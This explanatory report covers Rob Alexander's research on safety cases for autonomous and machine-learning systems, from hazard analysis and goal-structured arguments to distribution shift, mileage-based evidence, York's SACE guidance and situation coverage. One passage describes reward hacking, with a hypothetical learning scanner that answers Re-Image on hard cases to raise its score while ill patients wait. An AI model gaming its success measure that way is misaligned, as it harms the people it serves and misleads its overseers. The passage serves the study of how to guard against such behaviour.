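# Rob Alexander on safety cases and safety engineering for machine-learning systems

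## Safety cases and Alexander's early work on autonomous systems

Rob Alexander is a senior lecturer in computer science at the University of York in England who studies how engineers can show that robots and other autonomous systems are safe. An autonomous system makes decisions without direct human control. York's staff page *Rob Alexander* lists Alexander's interests as analysing and testing autonomous robots, using simulation to find hazards, and evaluating empirically whether safety engineers' methods work. The interest in simulation goes back to a doctoral thesis, *Using Simulation for Systems of Systems Hazard Analysis*, which Alexander's publication list dates to September 2007. A system of systems is a group of separate systems, such as aircraft sharing an airspace, whose interactions can cause accidents. An undated University of Sheffield profile, *Dr Rob Alexander*, names Alexander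 as chair of the Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), part of a UK association called the Safety-Critical Systems Club.

Safety engineering developed around machines whose behaviour designers specify in advance, but a machine-learning component learns its behaviour from data. In much of his later work, nearly all of it with co-authors, Alexander examines how far established safety engineering still applies to such components. His papers from 2007 to 2010 dealt with an earlier version of the problem, which was what happens to a safety argument when a machine takes over decisions that a person used to make.

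### From hazard to safety case

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. For a wheeled robot that carries boxes around a warehouse, one hazard is moving towards a person it has not detected. The collision would be the accident. Engineers concentrate on the hazard because they can still act to prevent the accident at that point.

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for a system's hazards, their causes and their effects. An analyst would go through each of the robot's functions and ask how it could go wrong. The camera might miss someone in dark clothing, a worker might step out from behind a shelf, or the brakes might be worn. The effects range from a bruise to a crushed leg, depending on the robot's speed and load.

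A safety requirement states what the system or a part of it must do, or never do, to control a hazard. An example with invented figures shows how one might be derived. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 1 metre while reacting and another v²/2a = 1 metre while braking, so it stops in 2 metres and 1.5 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.25 metres in that time. A requirement to detect anyone in the robot's path at 5 metres or more therefore leaves 0.75 metres to spare. If the person runs at 3 metres per second, the robot must detect them at 6.5 metres to avoid a collision, so the 5-metre requirement is adequate only in a warehouse where people walk.

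The UK Ministry of Defence uses a somewhat wider definition, which also covers requirements that contribute to the evidence of safety. A rule that the robot must log every emergency stop would count.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that links safety claims, which it calls goals, to the strategies, context and evidence that support them. The robot's diagram might contain this:

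- Top claim: the robot is safe enough to carry boxes in this warehouse while staff are present.
- Context: a flat, dry floor, a speed limit of 2 metres per second, and trained staff who do not run.
- Strategy: argue separately about each hazard that the analysis found, and about the analysis itself.
- Sub-claim: the robot detects people in its path at 5 metres or more. Evidence: trials with people of different heights, postures and clothing, under the warehouse's own lighting.
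- Sub-claim: the robot stops within 2 metres of detecting someone. Evidence: braking tests with a full load and worn brakes.
- Sub-claim: the hazard analysis missed nothing important. Evidence: an independent review, and incident records from similar robots.

Such an argument is inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the top claim more credible without proving it. If the robot detects the person in all of 1,000 independent trials, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than about 3 people in 1,000. In a warehouse with a thousand encounters a day, that still allows up to about three misses a day. The figure applies only if the trials resemble the real warehouse, and that resemblance needs its own argument. The last sub-claim is also hard to support, because it concerns hazards that nobody thought of.

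### Why British practice moved from rules to arguments

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the origins of the safety case to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and its conceptual basis to the 1990s. Before that, companies mostly showed that they were safe by following a code. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes a marked shift across Europe from such compliance to requiring developers and operators to argue, with evidence, that their systems were acceptably safe. Tim Kelly, a York safety engineer who did much to develop GSN, co-wrote most of Alexander's early papers.

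Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, names the Windscale nuclear accident, the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash among the accidents that made people reconsider how they managed safety. According to Kelly, the industries involved already had safety standards, but these were often prescriptive codes.

A code might require every warehouse vehicle to carry a flashing light and a bumper switch. The robot's manufacturer could fit both and the robot could still run someone over, because whoever wrote the rule had a slower vehicle in mind. Complying with the rule doesn't show that the rule suits the machine. Codes also tend to be based on past accidents, and a new kind of machine has not had any yet. A safety case makes the people who know the design best responsible for showing that it is safe. However, those people also want to conclude that it is safe, and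 a well-written argument can convince readers of more than its evidence supports.

British defence projects worked under one such regime. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, usually cited as Def Stan 00-56 Issue 4, came out on 1 June 2007 and replaced an interim issue from December 2004. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues describe it as goal-based in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*. The standard requires a structured argument, supported by diverse evidence, that a system is safe for a defined purpose in a defined environment. The developer decides how to build that argument.

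### Three candidate structures

This freedom was a problem for autonomous systems. Unlike the makers of crewed aircraft, the makers of a drone that chose its own route had no long-standing safety arguments to use as examples.

Alexander, Martin Hall-May and colleagues delivered their final report, *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (2007), less than three weeks after Issue 4 appeared. That summer, Alexander, Hall-May and Kelly presented two papers on certifying autonomous systems, one of them about UK military safety standards. The next year, Nicola Herbert, later listed at the defence company BAE Systems, joined Alexander and Kelly to write *Structuring Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2008). They wrote that the standard required a safety case before anyone could certify an autonomous system, but that no current guidance told developers how to structure one.

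They reviewed several plausible approaches and named three. This report reconstructs the arguments for and against each, partly from the group's later papers, and does not reproduce the 2008 paper's own objections.

The first approach argues that the machine is equivalent to a human. Society already accepts trained forklift drivers, so if the warehouse robot drives at least as safely as they do, it should be acceptable too. This approach is attractive because it supplies a ready-made threshold for "safe enough", but it requires somebody to know everything relevant that the driver does. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009), in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, doubt that anyone knows this, and cite an example from air traffic control, where controllers used paper flight progress strips to keep track of aircraft. One experiment found few short-term problems when controllers worked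 without the strips, but a qualitative study found that controllers used them over a longer period in varied ways that the experiment had not addressed. Similarly, a machine could match a person on every task that someone thought to measure but fail to do another task that mattered. A robot might also hit fewer people on average than human drivers do, but hit some whom any driver would have seen.

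Equivalence is nevertheless still in use. The UK's Military Aviation Authority says in a notice (MAA, 2025) that showing performance "at least equivalent" to existing targets may be appropriate, provided those targets are still acceptable.

A developer can also derive the necessary capabilities from a level-of-autonomy scheme, which grades machines from remote control to full independence. The developer finds the system's level, lists the capabilities that a machine at that level needs, and makes each one a claim in the safety case. However, the level describes who takes the decisions and gives little information about what can go wrong. A warehouse robot and a crop-spraying drone could be at the same level but share hardly any hazards. Ten years later, Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018) set out a related working principle in *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, written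 for SASWG. They wrote that solutions covering every system at a given autonomy level may come eventually, but are rarely practical until people have found many solutions for particular cases.

The remaining approach began from the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*, published in 2007. The guide sets out precepts for running a programme and for operating and designing unmanned systems. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly tried to derive an explicit rationale for it by asking which hazard each precept controls, and whether the precepts together would support a claim that the system is safe. If they did, a developer could use the rationale as the outline of a safety case. But a list of sensible precepts need not add up to an argument, because some hazard might have no precept at all, and a reader could not tell this from the list.

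The authors used the review to produce what they called an initial recommended approach. They also concluded that much of the published advice on autonomous system safety was "either of very low value or potentially dangerous". This was an expert opinion formed while trying to apply the advice, so it carries some weight, but it doesn't measure how often the advice misled people. In a 2009 paper on human roles, the group criticises two habits of thought that would fit that description. One is to answer every hazard with the assurance that the operator will prevent it. The other is to count the benefit of having no crew on board more than once. Removing the crew reduces the risk to life, and against a fixed standard of tolerable risk, a designer can use that reduction to justify, say, less reliable components, but only once. The group complains that many people use it repeatedly.

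Alexander, Herbert and Kelly assessed the American guide in an August 2009 paper, *A Critique of the "Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition"*. The SASWG paper later cited the critique to illustrate the general fault of guidance that claims to be about autonomous systems but spends many words on established safety practice. In a footnote, Alexander and colleagues added that the critique had assumed the guide's readers were safety engineers, "which is probably not correct". The guide's instructions to apply its precepts and address them at design reviews are directed at programme managers, which supports the footnote. Managers may well need to read about standard safety practice if they do not already know it.

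This considerably weakens the complaint about repetition. It is less helpful to anyone who hoped to build a safety case from the guide, because a document can serve managers well and still lack the argument that a British developer had to supply. It also does not change the 2008 assessment of the rest of the published advice.

### Where the human goes

The authors next developed a basic method for deriving safety requirements for autonomous systems, which they presented in July 2009. To analyse a system, an engineer must say what belongs to it and what belongs to its environment, and while working on the method they found that it is unclear where people belong in autonomous systems. This difficulty became the subject of the paper on human roles, published that October. The Ministry of Defence paid for this work through a research centre on systems engineering for autonomous systems.

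Alexander and colleagues identify seven roles that people can play in autonomous systems, and warn that ignoring any of them leaves some safety risk unaddressed. A person may stand by to intervene, perform tasks that the machine cannot, or supply general intelligence. People also interpret between the machine and other people, maintain it, work alongside it, and rescue it when it gets stuck. As an example of this last role, which is easy to forget, the paper cites a British Army officer killed in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a downed drone.

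The operator's role of standing by to intervene gets the closest scrutiny because safety arguments rely on it so readily. Anyone who counts the operator as a safety function has to argue that the operator will perform it reliably. Experience in the nuclear and chemical industries shows why this is hard. Plant operators struggle to stay vigilant through long quiet periods, then must act suddenly without the practice or understanding they need. A worker who watches twenty warehouse robots on a screen is in the same position. Pilots and air traffic controllers face this problem much less because their work keeps them busy, so a good record with human pilots is little evidence that human supervisors of drones will be reliable.

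When autonomous systems work alongside people, each must be able to predict what the other will do, at least where safety depends on it. A car can safely drive on either side of an empty road, but the Highway Code makes everyone keep left so that traffic can flow both ways. An autonomous system may likewise have to give up some performance to be predictable, and the authors think one could be "too clever and flexible to be safe".

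The 2009 paper claimed that general intelligence was still limited to humans, since even the most advanced planning and learning algorithms needed extensive configuration for each task. That no longer describes present-day general-purpose models. The paper's point about judgement still holds. Following a procedure in the real world takes interpretation and judgement, so a designer who removes the person must find out what judgement that person was exercising.

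For practical use, the authors propose the "Combined Autonomous System", which consists of the machine, its control interface and one responsible operator. The engineer analyses this unit in a set of expected scenarios to identify the events it must respond to. From outside, the combined system looks the same as a crewed one, so its autonomy affects the design but not the top-level requirements. This keeps part of the human-equivalence idea, because the whole system must meet the same demands as before, but it doesn't assume that the machine alone equals a person.

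The authors rate the proposal as only adequate. Making a single operator responsible suits the law and politics, but it also encourages investigators to look for one person to blame. The authors would prefer to model the whole system, including the responsibilities, capabilities and limits of both people and machines. They associate this approach with the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. In 2009 they could not name a textbook that would guide a beginner through it, and the paper reports no trial of either approach. Fuller guidance from York came much later, in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026).

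The authors also hope for better tools to study people and machines together, including simulation, the subject of Alexander's thesis. Simulation lets engineers explore far more scenarios than field trials could, without the danger. But it cannot guarantee that what happens in the model will happen in the world. Programmers can also add so much detail that nobody understands the model any more, and the authors warn that attractive graphics may then persuade an audience that cannot check the model.

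## What carries over to learned systems and what breaks

Most of safety engineering still applies to machines that learn. In their 2018 paper, written on behalf of the working group SASWG, Alexander and colleagues said that autonomous systems inherit essentially all the safety concerns of conventional ones. A warehouse robot with a learned vision system still has brakes that wear and a battery that can catch fire, and engineers already know how to handle both. The group therefore limited its guidance to the concerns that autonomy adds. If this led a developer to a requirement that an existing standard covered, such as the aviation software standard DO-178C, the guidance should stop there.

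Members had seen earlier initiatives fail, "often drowning in a mire of complexity or vague generality", and chose their working principles to avoid this. They took on any system for which it is currently hard to make a convincing safety argument, rather than argue about where "automatic" ends and "autonomous" begins. They would consider security and ethics only where these affect safety. They would first set objectives for what a safe system must achieve, then leave the developer to work out how to meet them. Where nobody knew how to meet an objective, they promised to say so. This gives little help to a developer with a deadline, but prescribing immature methods would have repeated the fault of the old safety codes.

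*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues, 2019) contains the group's first set of objectives, known as SCSC-153 after the Safety-Critical Systems Club. It covered only the computation that turns an input into an output. The 2020 edition added objectives for the architecture around the computation, which has to tolerate faults, and for the whole platform, for which the developer defines safe behaviour. In a self-driving car, route planning is a computation, a sanity check on the planned route is part of the architecture, and the car is the platform.

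The third edition, SCSC-153B (SCSC, 2022), has 19 objectives for the computation alone, each with examples of how a developer might meet it. Several projects had applied the objectives by then, but the group still considered the theoretical justification for them much stronger than the practical one. The University of York recommends SCSC-153B to readers of SACE, its own guidance on whole autonomous systems. The latest edition is *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (SCSC, 2024).

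### Hazard analysis of a learned controller

Hazard analysis carries over well. In 2021 Hodge, Hawkins and Alexander published a navigation system for a small drone that searches for problems such as gas leaks, and analysed the system's safety. They trained a neural network on a simulated grid by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties for its actions. The network received only the contents of the four neighbouring cells and the distance to the target in each direction. It gained a point for reaching the target, and lost a point for hitting an obstacle and a little for every step.

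They used functional failure analysis, which involves taking each function of a system and working out what happens if the system fails to perform it, performs it when it shouldn't, or performs it wrongly. The navigator might plan a collision, the drone might move without a plan or against it, or its collision-avoidance system might fail to act. Any of these could be catastrophic. They derived the requirement that the navigator shall never plan a move that leads to a collision.

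This procedure is the same for programmed and trained functions. The authors call their results elementary, but add that working through the functions in order gives a developer grounds for claiming to have found all the hazardous failures.

Showing that the navigator meets the requirement is much harder. A programmer could write a rule that forbids moves into an occupied cell, whereas training only penalizes such moves. The authors write that their training met the requirement, but their test results don't support the word "never". The version they rated best overall reached the target on 1,994 of 2,000 random 32-by-32 grids with 32 obstacles, and on 1,739 of 2,000 with 256 obstacles. In the other runs it crashed or ran out of steps, and the authors noticed that versions with a memory, including this one, tended to crash rather than get stuck. In a real drone, a separate collision-avoidance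 system would override the navigator, so these failures need not become accidents, but the safety case would then depend heavily on that system.

More test runs would not be enough. Even on a 16-by-16 grid, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁰ ways to place 32 obstacles. The authors argue that a thousand very similar runs are worth less than one run in a new kind of situation. Their simulation also assumed that the sensors were faultless, there was no wind and all obstacles were equally dangerous. They would therefore want separate evidence about the training, the finished model and the complete drone.

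### A scanner with no safe answer

Alexander and colleagues built their 2018 argument around a fictitious medical device. A scanner takes an image of a patient, and a neural network gives one of three outputs: Re-Image (take another picture), Treatment (start a course of treatment with unpleasant and possibly serious side effects), or All-Clear (no further action is necessary). The developers freeze the network after training, so the same image always gets the same answer.

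A warehouse robot can usually stop when its uncertainty is high, but the scanner has no default output that would make it safe. All-Clear leaves an ill patient untreated, Treatment harms a healthy one, and Re-Image delays treatment for people who need it and causes healthy people unnecessary worry.

The group describes the scanner as unrealistically simple, and argues that if nobody can demonstrate its safety, there may be little chance of demonstrating the safety of self-driving cars. This is reasonable, though the scanner is harder in one respect, because a car can often slow down when its software is uncertain.

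### Close to solved: distribution shift

A network's test results apply only to patients like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build a model and the data it meets in use. The group distinguishes three forms, which might affect the scanner like this:

- Covariate shift changes the inputs. The hospital buys a new scanner that produces brighter images. Each image still calls for the same diagnosis, but the network has never seen images like these.
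- Prior probability shift changes how common each correct answer is. The hospital moves the device from a specialist clinic to general screening, where far fewer patients are ill.
- Concept shift changes the relationship between input and correct answer. Doctors learn that a certain small growth is harmless, so images that used to call for Treatment now call for All-Clear.

A prior probability shift can do damage even if the network works as well as before. In a hypothetical example separate from Re-Image, a network detects 90 per cent of ill patients and wrongly sends 5 per cent of healthy ones for treatment. In a clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, it sends 900 ill and 450 healthy people for treatment. In screening, where 100 of 10,000 are ill, it sends 90 ill and 495 healthy people. Two-thirds of the people sent for treatment in the clinic are ill, compared with fewer than one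 in six in screening.

Software can detect brighter images by comparing them with the training data. It can't detect the concept shift this way, because the images look the same as before, so the hospital has to find out what happened to the patients.

In 2018 the group wanted the data a system receives in use to be statistically indistinguishable from its development data. It considered the problem nearly solved because detection techniques existed and engineers only had to work out how to use them adequately in safety-critical work. By 2022 SCSC was warning against too rigid a comparison. Developers often add rare or synthetic cases to the training data on purpose, so a sound system can fail the comparison. Some statistical differences also have no effect on performance, and some data that differ in meaning from the development data look statistically similar to it. Engineers therefore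 have to know which differences matter, which is harder than the group's 2018 judgement suggests. The problem now concerns insurers too, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) deals with pricing the risk of driverless cars when their operating conditions change.

The group also put some forms of human oversight in this category. A doctor could check a sample of diagnoses, but a disagreement reveals an error by the network only if the doctor is right. A developer who calls the network advisory must show that doctors can check its advice independently. Investigators must also not automatically blame a doctor who ignores the advice if things go badly. The group thought that solving only the problems in this category would probably not be enough to deploy "anything of note" safely.

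### Unclear: data, errors, libraries and coverage

A separate team should check the finished network on data that its developers never used. Alexander and colleagues call this "validation data". Machine-learning practitioners call it test data, and use "validation data" for the set that developers use to tune a network while building it. A reader who confused the two could accept a tuning score as the final check, but tuning scores overstate a network's performance because its developers chose the version that did best on that set. SCSC-153B calls the independent set "verification data".

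Nobody has settled how much independence is enough. Two teams might collect images of different patients from the same hospital, where the scanner in the cancer ward leaves a small mark on every image. The network could learn to recognise the mark instead of the cancer and still pass both teams' tests.

Testers of conventional software deliberately try to provoke known errors, such as a number too large for its storage space. In 2018 the group knew of no comparable list of errors for neural networks, though it could name adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the output changes badly. SCSC-153B adds others, including wrong labels, too few examples of rare events, and networks that memorise their training data. But it acknowledges that engineers are less sure how to detect and correct such errors.

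The software libraries for building networks are a further weakness, because nobody wrote them to safety-critical standards. A library runs through the whole system, so engineers can't isolate it and monitor its inputs and outputs. Errors are also hard to notice, because training involves chance and faulty code can appear to work. The group called this a marketplace problem and hoped for certified libraries. In 2022 SCSC still described the libraries as generally less rigorous, and suggested comparing results from independently written ones or rewriting the chosen algorithm from scratch.

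Engineers also lack an agreed measure of how much testing is enough. For conventional software, they can count how many of the program's statements and branches their tests have run. A typical neural network performs the same calculations on every image, so testing one image could run nearly all of the code and show almost nothing about how the network will handle the next. Researchers have proposed counting which artificial neurons become active, or looking for the largest region of possible inputs that contains no test case. Alexander's proposal, situation coverage, counts the situations a robot has faced. SCSC-153B mentions situation coverage and warns that counting neurons is not equivalent to counting statements or branches.

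### Perhaps unsolvable

Online learning, which continues while a system is in use, worried the group most. In what researchers call reward hacking, a learning system meets its designers' written definition of success without doing what they wanted. Suppose the scanner kept learning and its score was the share of Treatment and All-Clear decisions that later proved correct. It could raise its score by answering Re-Image whenever a case was difficult, while ill patients waited. Testers have a chance to notice this before release if the system learns offline, but an online learner can start doing it after release.

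Engineers could add a conventional monitor that blocks dangerous outputs, but the group doubted that this could easily give strong guarantees and still leave the system enough freedom to be useful. In 2022 SCSC treated reward hacking as a typical error and suggested countermeasures, such as training in one simulation and evaluating in another. For online learning, it suggested accepting new data only if they resemble what the system has already seen. These ideas make the problem look more tractable than in 2018, but SCSC notes that a second simulation would be expensive.

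Unknown unknowns are a more basic obstacle, since no safety argument can cover a danger that nobody has thought of. A search can reveal some of these dangers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan, and found previously unknown unsafe scenarios, which they report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. This is useful to the developers, but they still do not know how many such scenarios remain.

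Systems that are safe on their own can also be dangerous when they interact, if they were designed separately. The group compares this with flash crashes in financial markets, which simple automatic trading programs can cause. A central authority could simulate every maker's cars together, but it would need an accurate and current model of each. If two designs conflicted, it would also have to decide which company must change its design, without favouring the one that reached the market first.

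### Can accumulated miles prove a car safe?

Alexander and colleagues also reject several popular solutions, most prominently the idea of putting autonomous cars on the road until they have driven enough miles to show that they are safe. If fatalities occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per 100 million miles, a company must drive far enough without a fatality that cars with exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. So e^(−n/100,000,000) = 0.05, which gives n = 100 million × ln 20, or about 300 million miles. A single fatality along the way raises the required distance to about 474 million miles.

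Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before autonomous cars are released. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes their figure of 275 million miles to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

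The SASWG authors mainly object that a crash record comes from the car as a whole and nobody can relate it to particular parts of the design, so any change the manufacturer makes invalidates all of the evidence. This objection would hold even if the miles were easy to collect. Many of the miles are also "boring", whereas safety depends on rare emergencies.

Fleets have grown much larger since then. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million through March, so the fleet adds about 17 million miles a month. At that pace it would cover another 300 million miles in about a year and a half, but the calculation strictly applies only if Waymo leaves its software unchanged throughout.

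The objection is too strong if taken literally, since a new seat heater would not make the braking record worthless. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a safety engineers' mailing list, describes a more moderate approach, in which miles add to whatever confidence the developer had before the driving began. Its author still finds it useful to do the calculations as if nothing had changed, because they expose claims that would be overoptimistic even under that assumption. A developer who changes the software has to argue which evidence still applies, and a mileage total does not show that.

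Waymo reports about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95 per cent fewer than the roughly 58 expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury. These are the company's own comparisons, but outsiders have reached similar conclusions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag, the researchers counted 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, and excluded motorways because Waymo did not use them during the study period.

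The record also supports more analysis than the 2018 paper suggested. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the benchmark, while front-to-rear crashes were 48 per cent below it. But this breakdown sorts crashes by what happened on the road and doesn't identify the part of the software responsible, so an engineer can't use it to predict which update would undo the improvement.

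These studies are strong evidence that Waymo's fleet, across its successive software versions, has injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same kinds of streets. They cannot yet establish a fatality rate below one per 100 million miles, since even 271.3 million miles without a death would fall slightly short. They also provide little evidence about a new city at first. In Austin the IIHS researchers found a crash rate 4 per cent above that of human drivers, but they had only about 555,000 miles to examine, in which average human drivers would have had about two crashes. Waymo now has 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes, but it had to operate in Austin to find this out. The company calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, which is close to the division that the SASWG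 argument implies.

### Explanations and examinations

Explanations of single decisions have a similar limit. Highlighting the part of an image that led the scanner to Treatment can help a developer find a fault or an investigator understand an accident, but nobody can inspect enough explanations to gain confidence in the network's overall behaviour. SCSC-153B adds that many learned algorithms respond too irregularly for anyone to extrapolate from even a large number of cases. Explanations can also cause a distribution shift. If doctors learn that the word "unusual" in their notes triggers a particular decision, they may start to write differently.

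The group also rejects the proposal to examine machines the way society examines people. A driving test can be short because the examiner relies on how people apply what they have learned to new situations. Adversarial examples show that learned systems do this differently, since a change too small to affect a person's judgement can reverse a network's output. Alexander and colleagues conclude that machines at least need radically different examinations, and that examining them may not be feasible.

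Liu and colleagues have since tried an examination designed for machines. Autoware.Universe showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they tested, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The examination clearly can identify a bad driver, and the result shows why one company's record is no evidence for another company's cars. A pass would be harder to interpret, because an examiner who sees a person turn safely across traffic at one junction can assume they will manage at the next, but would have to test that assumption for a machine.

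## Test evidence and York's assurance frameworks

A learned system that passes one test may fail a similar one, so its safety case has to explain which situations the testers chose and why those are enough. SACE, York's guidance on whole autonomous systems, sets out where this explanation belongs in the overall argument, and Alexander tries to supply it through his research on situation coverage.

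### The structure of a SACE safety case

Alexander co-wrote SACE version 1.1, which Hawkins and colleagues published in July 2026, but not version 1, from July 2022. The overall argument is the same in both. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The developer supports this by claiming that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains so outside it.

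The operating context includes the operational domain model (ODM), an explicit description of the conditions in which the developer intends the system to operate. It also includes the system's autonomous capabilities and the scenarios it could meet. For the warehouse robot, the ODM would include the flat, dry floor and staff who do not run. Carrying boxes would be a capability, and a worker stepping out from behind a shelf would be a scenario. The right level of detail for an ODM is hard to choose. An ODM that lists "doors" without their material does not identify glass doors, which a laser scanner may not detect, but one that lists every material, size and colour soon has too many combinations to analyse.

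The developer identifies the hazardous scenarios within the context and writes a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to control them. The developer then derives safety requirements for each level of the design. Every requirement needs evidence at its own level, at a more detailed level, or both. The robot might also leave its context, for instance by rolling onto a wet loading bay, so the developer has to show that the robot recognises the edge of its ODM, crosses it safely and then follows a strategy that keeps the risk acceptable.

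The top-level diagram uses white for what any safety case needs and colour for what autonomy makes new or affects most. Each of the eight SACE stages deals with a coloured element, either in this diagram or in a second one that covers the levels of the design. The division is therefore roughly as follows:

- White: the overall claim of safety, the description of the system, the definition of "sufficiently safe" with an argument that it is acceptable, and the claim that the developer has dealt with the hazards.
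- Coloured, top level: the arguments that the operating context is right, that the developer has found the hazardous scenarios, that the safe operating concept would control them, and that the system stays safe outside its context.
- Coloured, second diagram: the arguments about safety requirements, design decisions, hazardous failures that the design itself introduces, and verification.

Most of the coloured top-level arguments are about whether the developer's descriptions are correct and complete. A conventional safety case also depends on such descriptions, but the designer of a conveyor belt can list most of what it will encounter.

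SACE stops at the requirements for subsystems. For a learned component, such as the software that detects people, the developer turns to AMLAS. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. The developer first establishes the component's role in the system, then translates the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model. The other four stages cover the data, the training, the verification of the finished model and its deployment in the system. AMLAS mainly covers offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before deployment, so it gives little help with the online learning that worried SASWG most.

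Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, put a wider argument above SACE. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. An ethical argument at the top weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness. SACE provides a basis for the argument about the system, and AMLAS provides one for the argument about any model trained for a specific purpose. General-purpose models have a separate argument. Alexander is not an author of AMLAS or BIG.

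### What changed in the verification stage

The two versions of SACE differ mostly in Stage 8, which covers verification (producing evidence that the system meets its stated requirements). The change history does not record who made each edit.

In the 2022 version, Hawkins and colleagues told developers to put the verification activities and the reasons for them in a "verification log". The 2026 version moves these into a verification plan and keeps the log for recording what the testers did, who did it and when, what went wrong and how they fixed it. Suppose the warehouse robot detects the person in all 1,000 planned trials, but the testers logged another 40 that they abandoned because the camera had slipped on its mount. If cameras also slip in the warehouse, those 40 trials may matter more than the 1,000 successes.

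The developer must now also justify how the various activities add up to adequate verification overall. Simulated trials, track tests and braking tests could each be sound and still all assume a dry floor. The argument itself has new claims too, and some of the old ones have new numbers:

| Claim | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing shows that the system meets the requirement | G8.2 | G8.1 |
| The system passed the relevant tests | G8.3 | G8.3 |
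| The test cases are sufficient | G8.4 | G8.4 |
| The test platform represents the real system well enough | G8.5 | G8.6 |
| The testing was trustworthy | – | G8.5 |
| Formal verification shows that the system meets the requirement | G8.6 | G8.2 |
| The formal analysis was trustworthy | – | G8.9 |

One passage of the 2026 text still uses the 2022 numbers when it refers testers to G8.2 and users of formal verification to G8.6. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of the system always has certain properties.

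These edits make it harder to present a clean set of test passes as complete evidence. There is less evidence that anyone has tried the whole process. The 2022 version included a promise to validate SACE on case studies "in the coming months" and add the details to the document. The 2026 version drops that promise and still refers to case studies as planned. By comparison, Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

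### Situation coverage

Situation coverage could support claim G8.4, that the test cases are sufficient. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed the measure in *Situation coverage*, defining it as the proportion of the situations a robot could meet that appear in its tests. If a robot's designers never thought of snow, they may have written no code or requirement for it, so testers could run all of the code, check every requirement and still miss the problem. *Situation coverage* gives the example of a delivery robot that swerves off an icy road onto what it takes for grass and slides towards a group of children, one of them holding a sledge.

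Testers measure situation coverage by choosing some features of the environment, dividing each into a few values and counting how many of those values, or combinations of values, their tests include. The 2015 example has 15 shapes of road junction and 4 kinds of road user. Tests must cover 19 values if each shape and each kind of road user has to appear at least once, or 60 combinations if every kind of road user has to appear at every shape of junction.

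The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose the warehouse robot's testers choose five features with four values each: the lighting, the floor, the person's posture, the load and the person's position. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. But the features form only 10 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 value pairs. Sixteen tests can cover all of them:

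| Lighting | Dry floor | Wet floor | Dusty floor | Sloping floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 111 | 222 | 333 | 444 |
| Dim | 234 | 143 | 412 | 321 |
| Glare | 342 | 431 | 124 | 213 |
| Flickering | 423 | 314 | 241 | 132 |

Each cell is one test. The first digit gives the person's posture (1 standing, 2 walking, 3 crouching, 4 lying), the second the robot's load (1 none, 2 light, 3 heavy, 4 overhanging) and the third the person's position relative to the robot (1 ahead, 2 left, 3 right, 4 behind). For example, the test for dim light on a wet floor is 143, which has a standing person to the right of a robot with an overhanging load. Each test covers 10 of the 160 value pairs, so covering them all takes at least 16 tests. No pair appears in more than one test.

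These tests cover 100 per cent of pairs, 25 per cent of the possible combinations of three values (160 of 640) and 1.6 per cent of the full combinations (16 of 1,024). If the robot fails only when a person crouches on a wet floor in dim light, all 16 tests will miss the failure. A coverage figure therefore means little until the developer explains why those features, values and combinations are the ones that matter.

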